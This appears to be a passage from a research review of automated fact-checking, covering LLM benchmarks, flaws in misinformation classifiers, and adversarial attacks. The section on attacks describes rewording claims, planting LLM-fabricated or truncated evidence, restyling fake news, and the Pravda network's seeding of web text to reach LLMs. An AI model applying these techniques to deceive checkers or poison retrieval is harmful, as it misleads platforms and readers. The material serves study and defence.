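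These models are far from the strongest available. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the contest required systems to use openly available models, run on a single modest graphics processor and finish each claim within a minute. Usmanova and colleagues therefore ran a small extra test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on 63 claims from *AVERITEC* and 55 from ClimateCheck. Its accuracy was:

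| What Opus 4.8 received | AVERITEC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81% | 69% |
| The claim and retrieved documents | 38% | 60% |
| The claim and gold evidence | 87% | 71% |

Opus 4.8's 87% with gold evidence is the strongest *AVERITEC* result in any of these studies, but it is hard to interpret because the model scored 81% from the claim alone. Gold evidence raised the number of correct answers only from 51 to 55 of the 63 claims. The claims date from 2021 or earlier, and journalists published fact-checks of all of them, so many of the answers were probably in the model's training data.

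The model did much worse with retrieved documents, which fits the view that search is the weak step. But the search only matched words, so this test doesn't show how the model would do with a modern web search. A model that receives irrelevant documents and answers "not enough evidence" is also following its instructions, even though the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. Letting Opus 4.8 request a second search raised its accuracy on *AVERITEC* from 38% to 48% and lowered it slightly on ClimateCheck.

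Small score differences on these benchmarks mean little. Usmanova and colleagues had two LLMs review 40 of the models' errors, and in 38% of cases both LLMs either attributed the error to the official label or called the case debatable. The researchers advise readers to ignore differences of less than about five points.

### Looking up the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much reasoning, web search and a prepared database each add to fact-checking by LLMs. They gave 15 LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, the models had to identify which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given it, or say that they lacked information.

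Standard models working from memory had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. These scores are low partly because of the rating scale, on which a model gets no credit for answering "False" when PolitiFact wrote "Pants on Fire". Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better. Those that improved gained only 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Such small effects are plausible because reasoning can't supply facts the model hasn't learned.

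Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search switched on. The Gemini answers almost never linked to a page, so the search feature may have returned little that the models used.

The largest gains came from a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a search program gave the model the three, six or nine most similar summaries. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, and the average improvement across models was 233%. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs can match evidence to the right verdict when given good information, and that the main limit is access to that information.

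However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article on the claim being tested. The search program ranked that article among the first three results 96% of the time. The models therefore mainly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating. This is a realistic test of a tool that finds old fact-checks for repeated claims, but it doesn't show that the models could have reached the verdicts from evidence. Removing the verdicts from the database would have tested that.

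The gains from web search have a similar explanation. Without the database, the two GPT search models linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 44% to 46% of their answers. DeVerna and colleagues note that they didn't test breaking news. The models are also old now, and newer ones probably search better, but better search also finds published fact-checks more often.

### Scoring each step

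A score for the final verdict doesn't show which step of the fact-checking failed. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FactArena, which compares models at splitting the claim, gathering evidence, and writing a justification with a verdict. It tested sixteen LLMs from 2024 and 2025 on 400 complex claims. For each step, a panel of four of the same LLMs compared two anonymous answers and chose the better one, and no model judged its own answers. FactArena converted the results into ratings like those used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

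OpenAI's o3 came first with a rating of 1,320, against 1,128 for second-placed DeepSeek-R1, which means the panel would prefer o3 to DeepSeek-R1 about 75% of the time. The ranking did not follow accuracy closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most accurate verdicts, at 66.5%, but came fourth overall, and Llama 4 Maverick was 61% accurate but came twelfth. Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 35% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on a choice that is mostly between "supported" and "refuted". It may often have declined to choose, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the figure.

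The reliability of FactArena's ranking depends on its panel of four judges. On 100 comparisons, the panel's majority vote agreed with human experts 75% of the time, while one judge, o4-mini, agreed with them 85% of the time on its own. The evidence step is also artificial, because each model received only the title and short preview of the top Google result. The claims come from datasets built on Wikipedia. The ratings are better evidence of which models write convincing explanations than of which ones would find the facts.

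All 16 models gave the right verdict on 85 of the claims, but their average accuracy fell to 68% when the researchers reversed the meaning of those claims. A model that can judge a claim correctly should also judge its opposite correctly, so some of the original correct verdicts must have come from luck or a bias toward one verdict.

### Larger models and added roles

Extra computing power can be used to run a larger model, to repeat the question and combine the answers, or to split the job among several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 *AVERITEC* claims. Every system received the same documents, a mixture of the annotators' evidence and passages about other claims, and none could search, so the test measured only how well they read the documents and judged the claims.

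The Tribunal system has two LLM roles that propose findings for and against the claim, each with a quotation. Ordinary code checks that the quotations appear in the documents. An LLM auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side proposed it, and code works out the verdict from the remaining findings. If none remain, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough evidence".

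| System | Right, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| One model with 27 billion parameters | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| The smaller model, majority of five answers | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| The Tribunal, with the smaller model in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The larger model scored lower because it labelled 151 claims "not enough evidence", compared with 93 for the smaller model. The smaller model gave 153 correct definite verdicts and 50 wrong ones. The larger model gave 118 and 28, which is 35 fewer correct verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones. The larger model is therefore the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good (35 ÷ 22). An organisation whose reputation depends on not being wrong would probably put the harm higher than that.

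The Tribunal also lost because it abstained on almost half of the claims. It did better as a second opinion. When its verdicts replaced the smaller model's answers only on the claims it decided, the total rose to 195, about the same as five repeated answers at a similar cost. Using a larger model as the auditor, or one from a different company, did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

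These results are for fairly small open models with reasoning mode off. Differences of a few claims also mean little, because changing only the order of the documents in repeated readings changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims. The study is still a useful warning against crediting an elaborate system with an improvement that simple repetition would also give. In a separate test with the annotators' evidence removed, the systems still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

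### When the counter-evidence is missing

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) raised a more basic objection to this line of work in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (NLP stands for natural language processing). Misinformation spreads most easily when reliable information is scarce, as in the first days of an epidemic. A system that refutes claims by finding documents that contradict them will then find nothing. They compared automated systems with professional fact-checkers and concluded that the professionals refuted most false claims in a way that the systems, by design, could not.

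Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Nobody would have published a study showing that they don't. A journalist who traces the claim to its origin learns that it rests on the idea that making vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks, and can check that idea. Refuting the claim depends on knowing why people believe it, and a program that receives only the sentence may not find that reason.

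Glockner and colleagues also argued that benchmarks had hidden the problem. They held that realistic evidence must be sufficient to refute the claim and must not come from a fact-check of that claim. None of the datasets they surveyed met both conditions. They showed that models trained on a large dataset relied on fact-checks that had leaked into its evidence, which would not yet exist for a new claim.

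*AVERITEC* was partly a response to problems with earlier benchmarks. It limits evidence by date, which excludes most documents published after the claim, and it records who made each claim so that a system can consider why the person might have made it. Its guidelines also let annotators mark a claim "refuted" without a direct contradiction if evidence would be easy to find were the claim true. For example, they can refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian because much has been written about her and none of it says she is. But they could not refute a claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown, because the relevant officials did not publish in English and an announcement might not have been translated.

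An LLM that can search the web in many languages could settle some cases like the Indian one. It could also trace a claim to its origin. In a task of this kind at the 2026 CheckThat! contest, a system has to find the scientific study that a post mentions without linking to it.

Search helps much less when the missing fact is not online. For almost 30% of the *AVERITEC* claims, the original fact-checkers had contacted experts or people involved in the story and reported what they learned. Annotators reached a definite verdict on most of the dataset's claims without using the fact-checking articles, so other sources were often sufficient. But when a rumour about a local hospital first appears, calling the hospital may be the only way to check it.

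*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents a Japanese benchmark that gives some idea of how often good web sources fail to settle a claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from LLMs' answers to questions about misleading posts. They allowed evidence only from a fixed list of accountable websites, such as those of government bodies and newspapers, and excluded two fact-checking sites. Nearly every claim had several candidate pages, about nine on average, but human annotators marked 29% of the claims "not enough information". The figure might be lower with an unrestricted search. All six LLMs tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on background details, so an average score would overstate their usefulness.

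Date limits on searches also can't remove what a model already remembers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put the latest claims in the test portion of *AVERITEC*, so that a model trained before those claims appeared could not have seen the answers. The latest claims are from December 2021, but every current LLM was trained on later text. This probably explains why Opus 4.8 scored 81% without any evidence.

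Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence it is given. They ask the model for a verdict and the sentences it relies on, delete those sentences, and ask again, for several rounds. A model that depends on the evidence should soon switch to "not enough information", but the LLMs they tested often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence, or none. Keeping the verdict may sometimes be legitimate, because a document can contain a second sentence that supports it. They also trained models on paired examples, with the evidence present and with it removed, and these models depended more on the evidence than models with ordinary training.

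A model's memory is useful for checking an old rumour, but it contains nothing about events after its training. A model that presents a remembered or guessed verdict as if it came from its sources is most dangerous on claims about such events, because the reader can't tell that it didn't.

Web search therefore resolves part of the objection, because it works well when existing records contradict a claim or someone has already checked it. None of these studies measured how well it works on a false claim in its first hours. To do that, researchers would have to collect claims on the day they appear, run the systems at once, and compare the answers with the verdicts that fact-checkers publish days later.

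## Re-analyses of classifiers that judge by wording, source and spread

A search may find no evidence about a false claim in its first hours. Some classifiers don't need such evidence, because they judge a message by its wording, its publisher, or how people share it and reply to it. They often score above 90% on benchmarks, and several research groups have re-analysed them to find out what those scores measure.

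### What the classifiers read

A style classifier uses only the text. The simplest kind learns a weight for each word from labelled examples, then adds up the weights of the words in an article. A source classifier scores a whole website. A spread classifier uses a post together with the replies and reposts that follow it, usually with a graph neural network. The network represents each reply as a list of numbers, combines that list with those of the posts the reply is connected to, and classifies the result.

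| Judges by | Input | Usual source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text of an article or post | The publisher's rating, or a fact-check of a claim in the article |
| Source | A site's articles, web address, traffic and hosting | Published lists of rated websites |
| Spread | A post, its replies and reposts, sometimes the users' past activity | Fact-checks for false posts, often mainstream news for true ones |

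Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish labels for claims, articles and publishers. Claim labels are the most precise and cost the most. Publisher labels are cheap because one decision covers thousands of articles, and many researchers take them from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where lay volunteers rate news outlets. Publisher labels are a rough guide to individual articles. In *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023), people judged articles one by one, and their answers generally agreed poorly with the source labels.

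### Learning the publisher

Suppose a training set contains 100 articles from each of two invented outlets, the *Courier* and the *Beacon*. Five of the *Courier* articles are false, as are 40 of the *Beacon* articles. Every *Courier* article gets the label "reliable" and every *Beacon* article gets "unreliable". The *Beacon* ends each article with a photo credit, which the *Courier* never does.

A classifier that flags every article with a photo credit matches these labels perfectly, even on new articles from the same two outlets. But only 40 of the 100 articles it flags are false, a precision of 0.40. It would also flag every article from an honest third outlet that credits its photos, and pass any hoax written in the *Courier*'s style.

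In ISOT, a widely used collection, all 21,417 real articles come from Reuters and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier can tell the two groups apart without judging whether an article is true. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier only on each article's subject category and got an F1 of 1.000, because the two groups use different category names. After Verma removed the categories, the word "Reuters" and duplicate articles, F1 was still 0.981. It was 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most predictive words. "Said" and the names of weekdays were among the strongest predictors of "real", while "video" and "featured image" predicted "fake".

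The most important test used LIAR, a separate set of short political statements rated by PolitiFact. Three models trained on ISOT had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 on it, and all three were less accurate than a program that always answers "real". The comparison is a little unfair, since LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, but the results still give no sign that the models had learned anything general about falsity.

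When Verma trained classifiers on some news sections and tested them on others, the more powerful DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, did worse than a simple word-weighting model. DistilBERT flagged almost everything, and only 15% of its flags were right, compared with 70% for the simpler model. It had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training sections, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem. Testing on later articles did not reveal it either, because the outlets kept the same house styles from year to year.

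### The review of 248 papers

Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed research on misinformation detection published since 2009. They began with 23 highly cited surveys, followed their references, and added the most cited results from Google Scholar and 29 papers from security conferences. They recorded the detection target and evaluation method of each of the 248 papers and examined the methods of 87 in detail. The review covers English text and mostly leaves out LLMs.

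Among the papers that reported performance, about 70% gave an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Xiao and Mayer found several reasons to distrust such figures:

- Most methods detect a stand-in for falsity. Every classifier of whole articles did this, using cues such as strong emotion or a clickbait headline.
- Some data reveal the answer. LIAR, for example, includes each speaker's credibility record. In one study of websites, only 34% of the misinformation sites were still online, compared with all of the real news sites, so the classifier could have learned to recognise dead sites.
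- 42% of the article papers trained and tested on the same news topic.
- Fewer than 10% of all the papers tested on current data, and fewer than 5% tested in real time. The few that did so reported steep drops.

Xiao and Mayer also tried to obtain the code and data for 50 papers and found complete materials for 14. They wrote to 27 authors about other papers. Nine replied, and six of those supplied some of what was missing. Xiao and Mayer then re-ran three well-cited methods whose materials they could get, and reproduced the published results of all three.

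Xiao and Mayer found that one method, trained on ISOT, scored 99.5% on that dataset but 52% on a set of articles about the Syrian war. They also collected 100 true articles each from Reuters and *The New York Times*, and made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics. Accuracy on the mixed sets was about 50%. The classifier accepted 71% of the unaltered *Times* articles and 74% of the falsified ones. The Reuters figures are harder to interpret, since it accepted 73% of the original articles but none of the unaltered ones in the mixed set. The test is also severe, as an experienced editor with no access to evidence would probably miss a changed statistic too, but any method that reads only the text has the same limit.

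The second method looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Only one of its six features was more than 60% accurate by itself. That feature was how often an account commented on posts that known trolls had also commented on. The third method rates websites using their articles, traffic, web addresses and social media accounts. In 11 of 12 tests, the text alone did about as well as all the inputs together, so this source classifier relied mainly on writing style.

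Xiao and Mayer conclude that fully automated detection has limited value against misinformation written by people, and that the tasks researchers set often differ greatly from the problems platforms face. None of the papers targeted insinuation or leading questions, for example. Xiao and Mayer recommend studying systems in which software finds urgent cases, or posts similar to ones already flagged, and people make the decisions. Three replications are too few to represent 248 papers, but the review's counts of missing real-world tests don't depend on the replications.

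### New publishers and later years

The benchmark by Verhoeven and colleagues is a much larger test of whether publisher labels can produce a useful classifier. It contains 4.2 million articles published between 2017 and 2022 by 488 publishers, with publisher names masked. They score the classifier by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

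| What was new in the test articles | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| A new event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Even on familiar kinds of article, the classifiers scored only 0.43 to 0.56, far below the near-perfect results on ISOT. Their scores did not fall on pandemic coverage, apparently because established publishers covered the pandemic much as they had covered earlier events. Models trained on 2020 articles also did about as well on articles from 2021 and 2022. The classifiers did worst on outlets whose political leaning differed from that of the outlets they were trained on. If a platform trained such a classifier on left-leaning and centrist outlets, it would judge right-leaning ones only slightly better than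 by guessing.

More varied data reduced the average loss on unseen publishers, which grew from about 0.1 to 0.5 when Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the largest publisher in each category. They also compared a trained classifier with LLMs that reason before answering, on a sample of 28,000 articles. DeepSeek's model scored 0.52 and the classifier 0.41. But the LLM's reasoning often included prior information about the reliability of publishers and people, so part of its advantage probably came from recognising sources.

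### What replies and sharing add

Classifiers that judge a story by how it spreads should be less sensitive to house style, and on some benchmarks they reach 97% accuracy. In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) compared five of them with a simple model that averages the descriptions of all the posts and ignores how they are linked. On GossipCop, a set of celebrity stories shared on Twitter, the simple model was 90.8% accurate, four of the five classifiers were 91% to 92% accurate, and the fifth reached 96.1%. When they rewired the links at random, accuracy stayed above 90%.

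The links carried little information because over 75% of the posts were direct responses to the original article. On artificial data where the shape of the network did depend on the label, the graph models clearly performed better. Karn and Jensen's results are therefore evidence against the benchmarks more than against using spread to detect misinformation.

Splitting posts at random into training and test data also inflates these models' scores, because posts about the same rumour can end up in both sets (*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, 2022). In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) trained models on the oldest 70% of posts and tested them on the newest 20%. On one Twitter dataset with four labels, the accuracy of a model that uses the network of replies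 fell from 84% with a random split to 42%, compared with 24% for guessing. On a dataset from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, the same model's accuracy fell only from 89% to 84%.

The Chinese result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true posts in that set came from mainstream news sources and the false ones from Weibo's fact-checking service. A model could have kept its accuracy by recognising the writing of news organisations, as Verma's did. According to *It's about Time* (2023), rumours and non-rumours in the Weibo data also come from different periods, which gives a model another way to guess the label.

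*Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection* (Karnam, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), which split its data by date, provides better evidence for judging by spread. On Reddit posts and GossipCop stories, adding a record of which users had interacted with one another improved accuracy by 6% to 8% over using only the text of the original post. But 27% of the Reddit users did not appear in the training data, so the model had no history for them. The researchers filled the gap with the histories of similar users, which raised macro-F1 by 9% to 10% for users with no history. This substitution is reasonable for ordinary newcomers but unreliable for accounts that a campaign has just created.

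Signals from a post's spread also take time to appear. In the tests for *RumorGuard* (2026), all the models were relatively inaccurate when they had only the original post, and they improved as comments came in. Most such tests also use equal numbers of rumours and other posts, which *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) criticises as unrealistic. Rumours are a much smaller share of posts on a real platform, so precision would be lower there.

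### Combining small signals

One response to these failures is to have software detect credibility signals instead of giving a single verdict. These signals are small pieces of information that help someone decide how far to trust a text. They include political bias, persuasion techniques such as emotional appeals, and logical fallacies such as the slippery slope, which treats one step as certain to lead to disaster. A second program can then combine the signals into a score. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers on detecting these signals, selected from 13,243 search results.

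Srba and colleagues argue that separate signals are easier to explain than a "fake" label. Readers can see that an article has a clickbait title and cites no experts, and then judge the article for themselves. Signals also suit texts that can't be labeled simply true or false.

A study by Leite and colleagues provides evidence that combining signals helps. An LLM answered a set of questions about each article, such as whether it made sensationalist claims, and a statistical method combined the answers without needing human-labelled articles. Within a single subject, the method reached 86.7% of the performance of a model trained on labelled articles. When moved from one subject to another, such as from politics to celebrity gossip, it beat the trained model by 63%. The result depended on many signals rather than a small group of them.

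These signals only correlate with falsity, however, since honest campaigners also use emotional appeals and lies can be calm. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a publisher's use of emotional language depended more on its political leaning than on its reliability, so a score that relies on emotion may penalise outlets for being partisan. The usefulness of each signal also varies with the subject. In Leite's study, citing experts was informative for entertainment news, while the credibility of sources mattered mostly in politics.

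Srba and colleagues found very few datasets suited to testing such systems, particularly in languages other than English. In one, annotators recorded 16 signals and an overall credibility rating for each article, but it has only 40 articles. A Chinese study they cite followed Weibo posts from 2010 to 2020. Sentiment was a fairly stable clue to misinformation about climate change. For misinformation about genetically modified organisms, topic was the best clue, and a post's popularity was no help in any year.

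### The case for using them anyway

Style classifiers need very little computing power. Verma's word-weighting model scored about 3,000 articles a second on an ordinary processor, so it could score 180,000 in the one minute that the 2025 *AVERITEC* contest allowed for a single claim. Even a small LLM needs much more computing time. Verhoeven and colleagues took about 70 hours to run one with 8 billion parameters over their collection, while training and testing each of their own classifiers took about 12.5 hours on the same hardware.

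Style and source classifiers can also score a post as soon as it appears, before anyone has replied to it or written about it. False alarms matter less if the classifiers are used only to decide what people should read first.

For that job, the order of the scores matters more than the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are misleading and reviewers can read only 1,000. If they chose at random, they would find about 10 misleading ones. The word-weighting model had an AUROC of 0.987 in Verma's test on new sections of the same collection. If its scores for misleading and other posts follow bell curves of equal width, reviewers who read the 1,000 highest-scoring posts would find about 670 misleading ones. With an AUROC of 0.569, the best result on LIAR, they would find about 19 under the same assumption.

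Ranking posts by wording, source and spread is very useful when new posts resemble the training data but almost useless otherwise, and the classifier's scores may not show which is the case. Reviewers can find out by reading a random sample of posts alongside the high-scoring ones. If misleading posts are nearly as common in the random sample, the ranking has stopped working.

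## Tests of deliberate attacks on automated checkers

A checker can fail because new posts differ from its training data or because someone deliberately tries to fool it. To measure the damage from deliberate attacks, researchers change the text that a system receives, make sure they still know the right verdict, and count how many fewer answers the system gets right. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 such attacks on systems that check claims against evidence.

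### What the attacker controls

In 38 of the 53 attacks, the attacker changes only the claim, wording it so that the system reaches the wrong verdict. This assumes very little about the attacker, because anyone who posts a claim chooses its words. In nearly all of these tests, the attacker sees only the system's verdicts.

In 13 attacks the attacker leaves the claim unchanged and tampers with the evidence, either by adding documents to the collection the system searches or by altering documents already there. How realistic this is depends on the collection. Anyone can put up a new web page, but changing a page on a newspaper's site means breaking into it. Most of these tests use Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, though other editors may undo the change.

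The remaining two attacks change the claim and the evidence together. The researcher writes a new pair that states different facts, but the evidence still supports or refutes the claim as in the original. A system that compares the two should do as well as before, but one that has learned which phrases tend to occur in false claims will do badly. Few deceivers would gain anything from these attacks, since the new evidence correctly supports or refutes the new claim, so they are better understood as tests of whether the system uses the evidence at all.

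### Losses and defences

The table gives one measured loss for each kind of attack, all on the Wikipedia-based FEVER benchmark.

| What the attacker changes | Attacks surveyed | Attacks with a published defence | Example of accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 38 | 10 | 67.5% → 53.2% |
| The evidence | 13 | 2 | 70.8% → 29.0% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 81.8% → 58.7% |

The claim example comes from Kim and colleagues, who rewrote FEVER's claims in conversational language. The search step then found the right Wikipedia page for 72% of claims, down from 90%. But even when the system was given the right evidence, its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 57.3%, so most of the accuracy loss came from how it read the claim and evidence. People also post in this style with no intent to deceive, so a platform would see much of this loss even without an attacker.

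Du and colleagues tampered with the evidence by adding articles that a language model had fabricated. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 42.5% on claims whose correct verdict was "refuted", and from 69.0% to 15.6% on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence". The difference makes sense because a refuted claim has genuine documents against it that compete with the fabricated ones. When nobody has written anything reliable about a claim, the fabricated article may be all the system finds, and a system following its rules should then accept it.

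An attacker can also hide the truth without asserting a falsehood. When Abdelnabi and Fritz replaced evidence with versions that omitted the important parts, one system's accuracy on supported claims fell from 89.0% to 29.9%, mostly because its verdicts changed to "not enough evidence". This would be enough for an attacker who only wants to keep a true report from being confirmed.

Some reported drops in checkers' scores are inflated because the attack made claims ungrammatical or left them with the wrong label. Liu and colleagues give figures for three automatic methods of rewriting claims. The method that looked most damaging cut the systems' average FEVER score, which gives credit only when both the verdict and the evidence are right, to 0.34. But only 34% of its claims were grammatical and still had the correct label. When the scores were adjusted for this, the method was the least damaging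 of the three.

The defences restore less performance than the attacks remove. Changing only the claim and evidence pairs lowers systems' accuracy by more than 20 points. Giving less weight to training examples whose wording reveals the label recovered 3.3 points for BERT, and two related methods recovered more than 7.5. Another method, which subtracts the prediction a model would make using only the claim, added about 10 points on some reworded claims. When evidence was omitted, extra training improved systems' ability to recognise that the remaining evidence was insufficient by up to 16.8 points of macro-F1. Systems gave the wrong verdict more than 80% of the time on claims that require reasoning about the members of a group, and no published defence covers these claims.

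Most of these systems and defences are several generations old. Newer models probably cope much better with odd wording. Planted evidence is a harder problem for them, because even a model that interprets documents well depends on which documents it is given. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that most research still assumes clean evidence, and *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, judges the existing defences insufficient. Researchers have begun to measure the problem more carefully. *GPE* (2026) keeps each claim and its official verdict fixed while increasing the share of poisoned evidence, which shows how fast accuracy declines.

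*Attacks by Content* (2025) describes a defence that can withstand planted passages if there are fewer of them than the system retrieves. If a checker reads ten search results, the defence could still work with several planted ones but not with ten. It is therefore weakest on subjects where only the deceiver has published. The paper also recommends consulting earlier fact-checks.

Automated checkers also help attackers when they explain their verdicts. He et al. showed that a system's justifications can guide someone in writing evidence against it, and their attack succeeded against two recent systems that split claims into smaller questions. Fact-checkers can't simply stop publishing their reasons, because readers need them to judge the verdicts.

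### False news in a respectable style

Detectors that judge an article by its wording use no evidence that an attacker could poison, but the writer controls everything they assess. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used an LLM to rewrite false articles in the style of mainstream news organisations and real articles in the style of tabloids. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of articles, each half real and half false. The table shows macro-F1, out of 100, for RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and for SheepDog, the detector they designed to resist the attack.

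| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled articles | SheepDog, restyled articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN (reliable news against satire, hoaxes and propaganda) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

Llama 2, an open LLM with no special training for the task, fell the most, from 71 to 33 on LUN. A program that gave every article the same answer would also score 33. The trained detectors' scores fell much less on GossipCop, perhaps because true and false celebrity stories already read alike.

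The test overstates what a deceiver could achieve, since half of the drop in performance may come from the restyled real articles. A deceiver can restyle false stories but can't rewrite articles published by Reuters. The restyled real articles do show how a detector might misjudge an honest tabloid, which would harm the platform's users without helping the deceiver. The PolitiFact result is also uncertain because its test set has only 90 articles, so RoBERTa's drop there amounts to about ten of them.

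SheepDog trains on several versions of each article, written in different tones, and is penalized if its verdict changes between versions. Without those versions, its score on the restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, about the same as RoBERTa's. Some of its success may be specific to the test, because the same model, GPT-3.5, wrote both the training versions and the attack. But SheepDog also scored 93.0 on the original LUN articles, 11 points above RoBERTa. Those articles came from publishers missing from the training data, so SheepDog also seems to rely less on publishers' house styles.

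In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the emotional tone of articles but kept the facts. Detectors tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, whether or not they were true. To keep tone from affecting the verdict, the researchers had an LLM rewrite every article neutrally before the detector classified it. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the speed that makes style classifiers attractive.

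### How often deceivers do this

Laboratory tests measure how much accuracy a checker loses when someone attacks it, but not how many of the people posting real falsehoods have tried to fool one. A researcher can try many methods, knows the right answers, loses almost nothing by failing and publishes what worked. Many deceivers may not need to fool a checker, since most posts never go through one, and posting more copies or using fake accounts may be easier than rewriting. They also have to persuade people, and Liu and colleagues point out that few tests examine whether an attack that fools the system would get past a human reader. A claim so contorted that software misreads it may not convince anyone. Researchers have to study real campaigns to learn what deceivers do.

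The best-known campaign that resembles an evidence attack is the Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for "truth". *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed at least 193 of its sites. They first covered local news in Russia and Ukraine, but the day after Russia's full-scale invasion they turned to the occupied Ukrainian territories, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. The sites republish material from pro-Russian sources on a huge scale and produce nothing original. Within weeks of the report, the network expanded significantly in the EU, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024).

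NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. An English-language site in the network had only about 955 visitors a month, and the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. Publishing so many articles for so few readers suggests that the operators want to reach search engines and the programs that collect training text for LLMs, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". It could also mean that the operators are paid by volume, since automated copying is cheap.

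The articles can also reach models indirectly through Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources.

### The dispute over chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots repeated the network's claims. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false narratives, using three prompts for each. The "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

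Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 neutral yes-or-no questions: five from NewsGuard's report, three on widely debunked claims and five on obscure claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

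The choice of questions explains a good part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the falsehood as fact. Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. If NewsGuard's neutral questions had produced false answers only 5% of the time, its other two styles, which assume a falsehood or ask for one, would have needed a rate of about 48% to give its overall figure. That rate is plausible for such prompts. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

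Framing probably does not fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated a claim about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump when asked neutrally whether it had happened. NewsGuard also tested a wider range of chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did, and both that and timing may matter. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard published its report, so a chatbot that searched the web could have found the correction.

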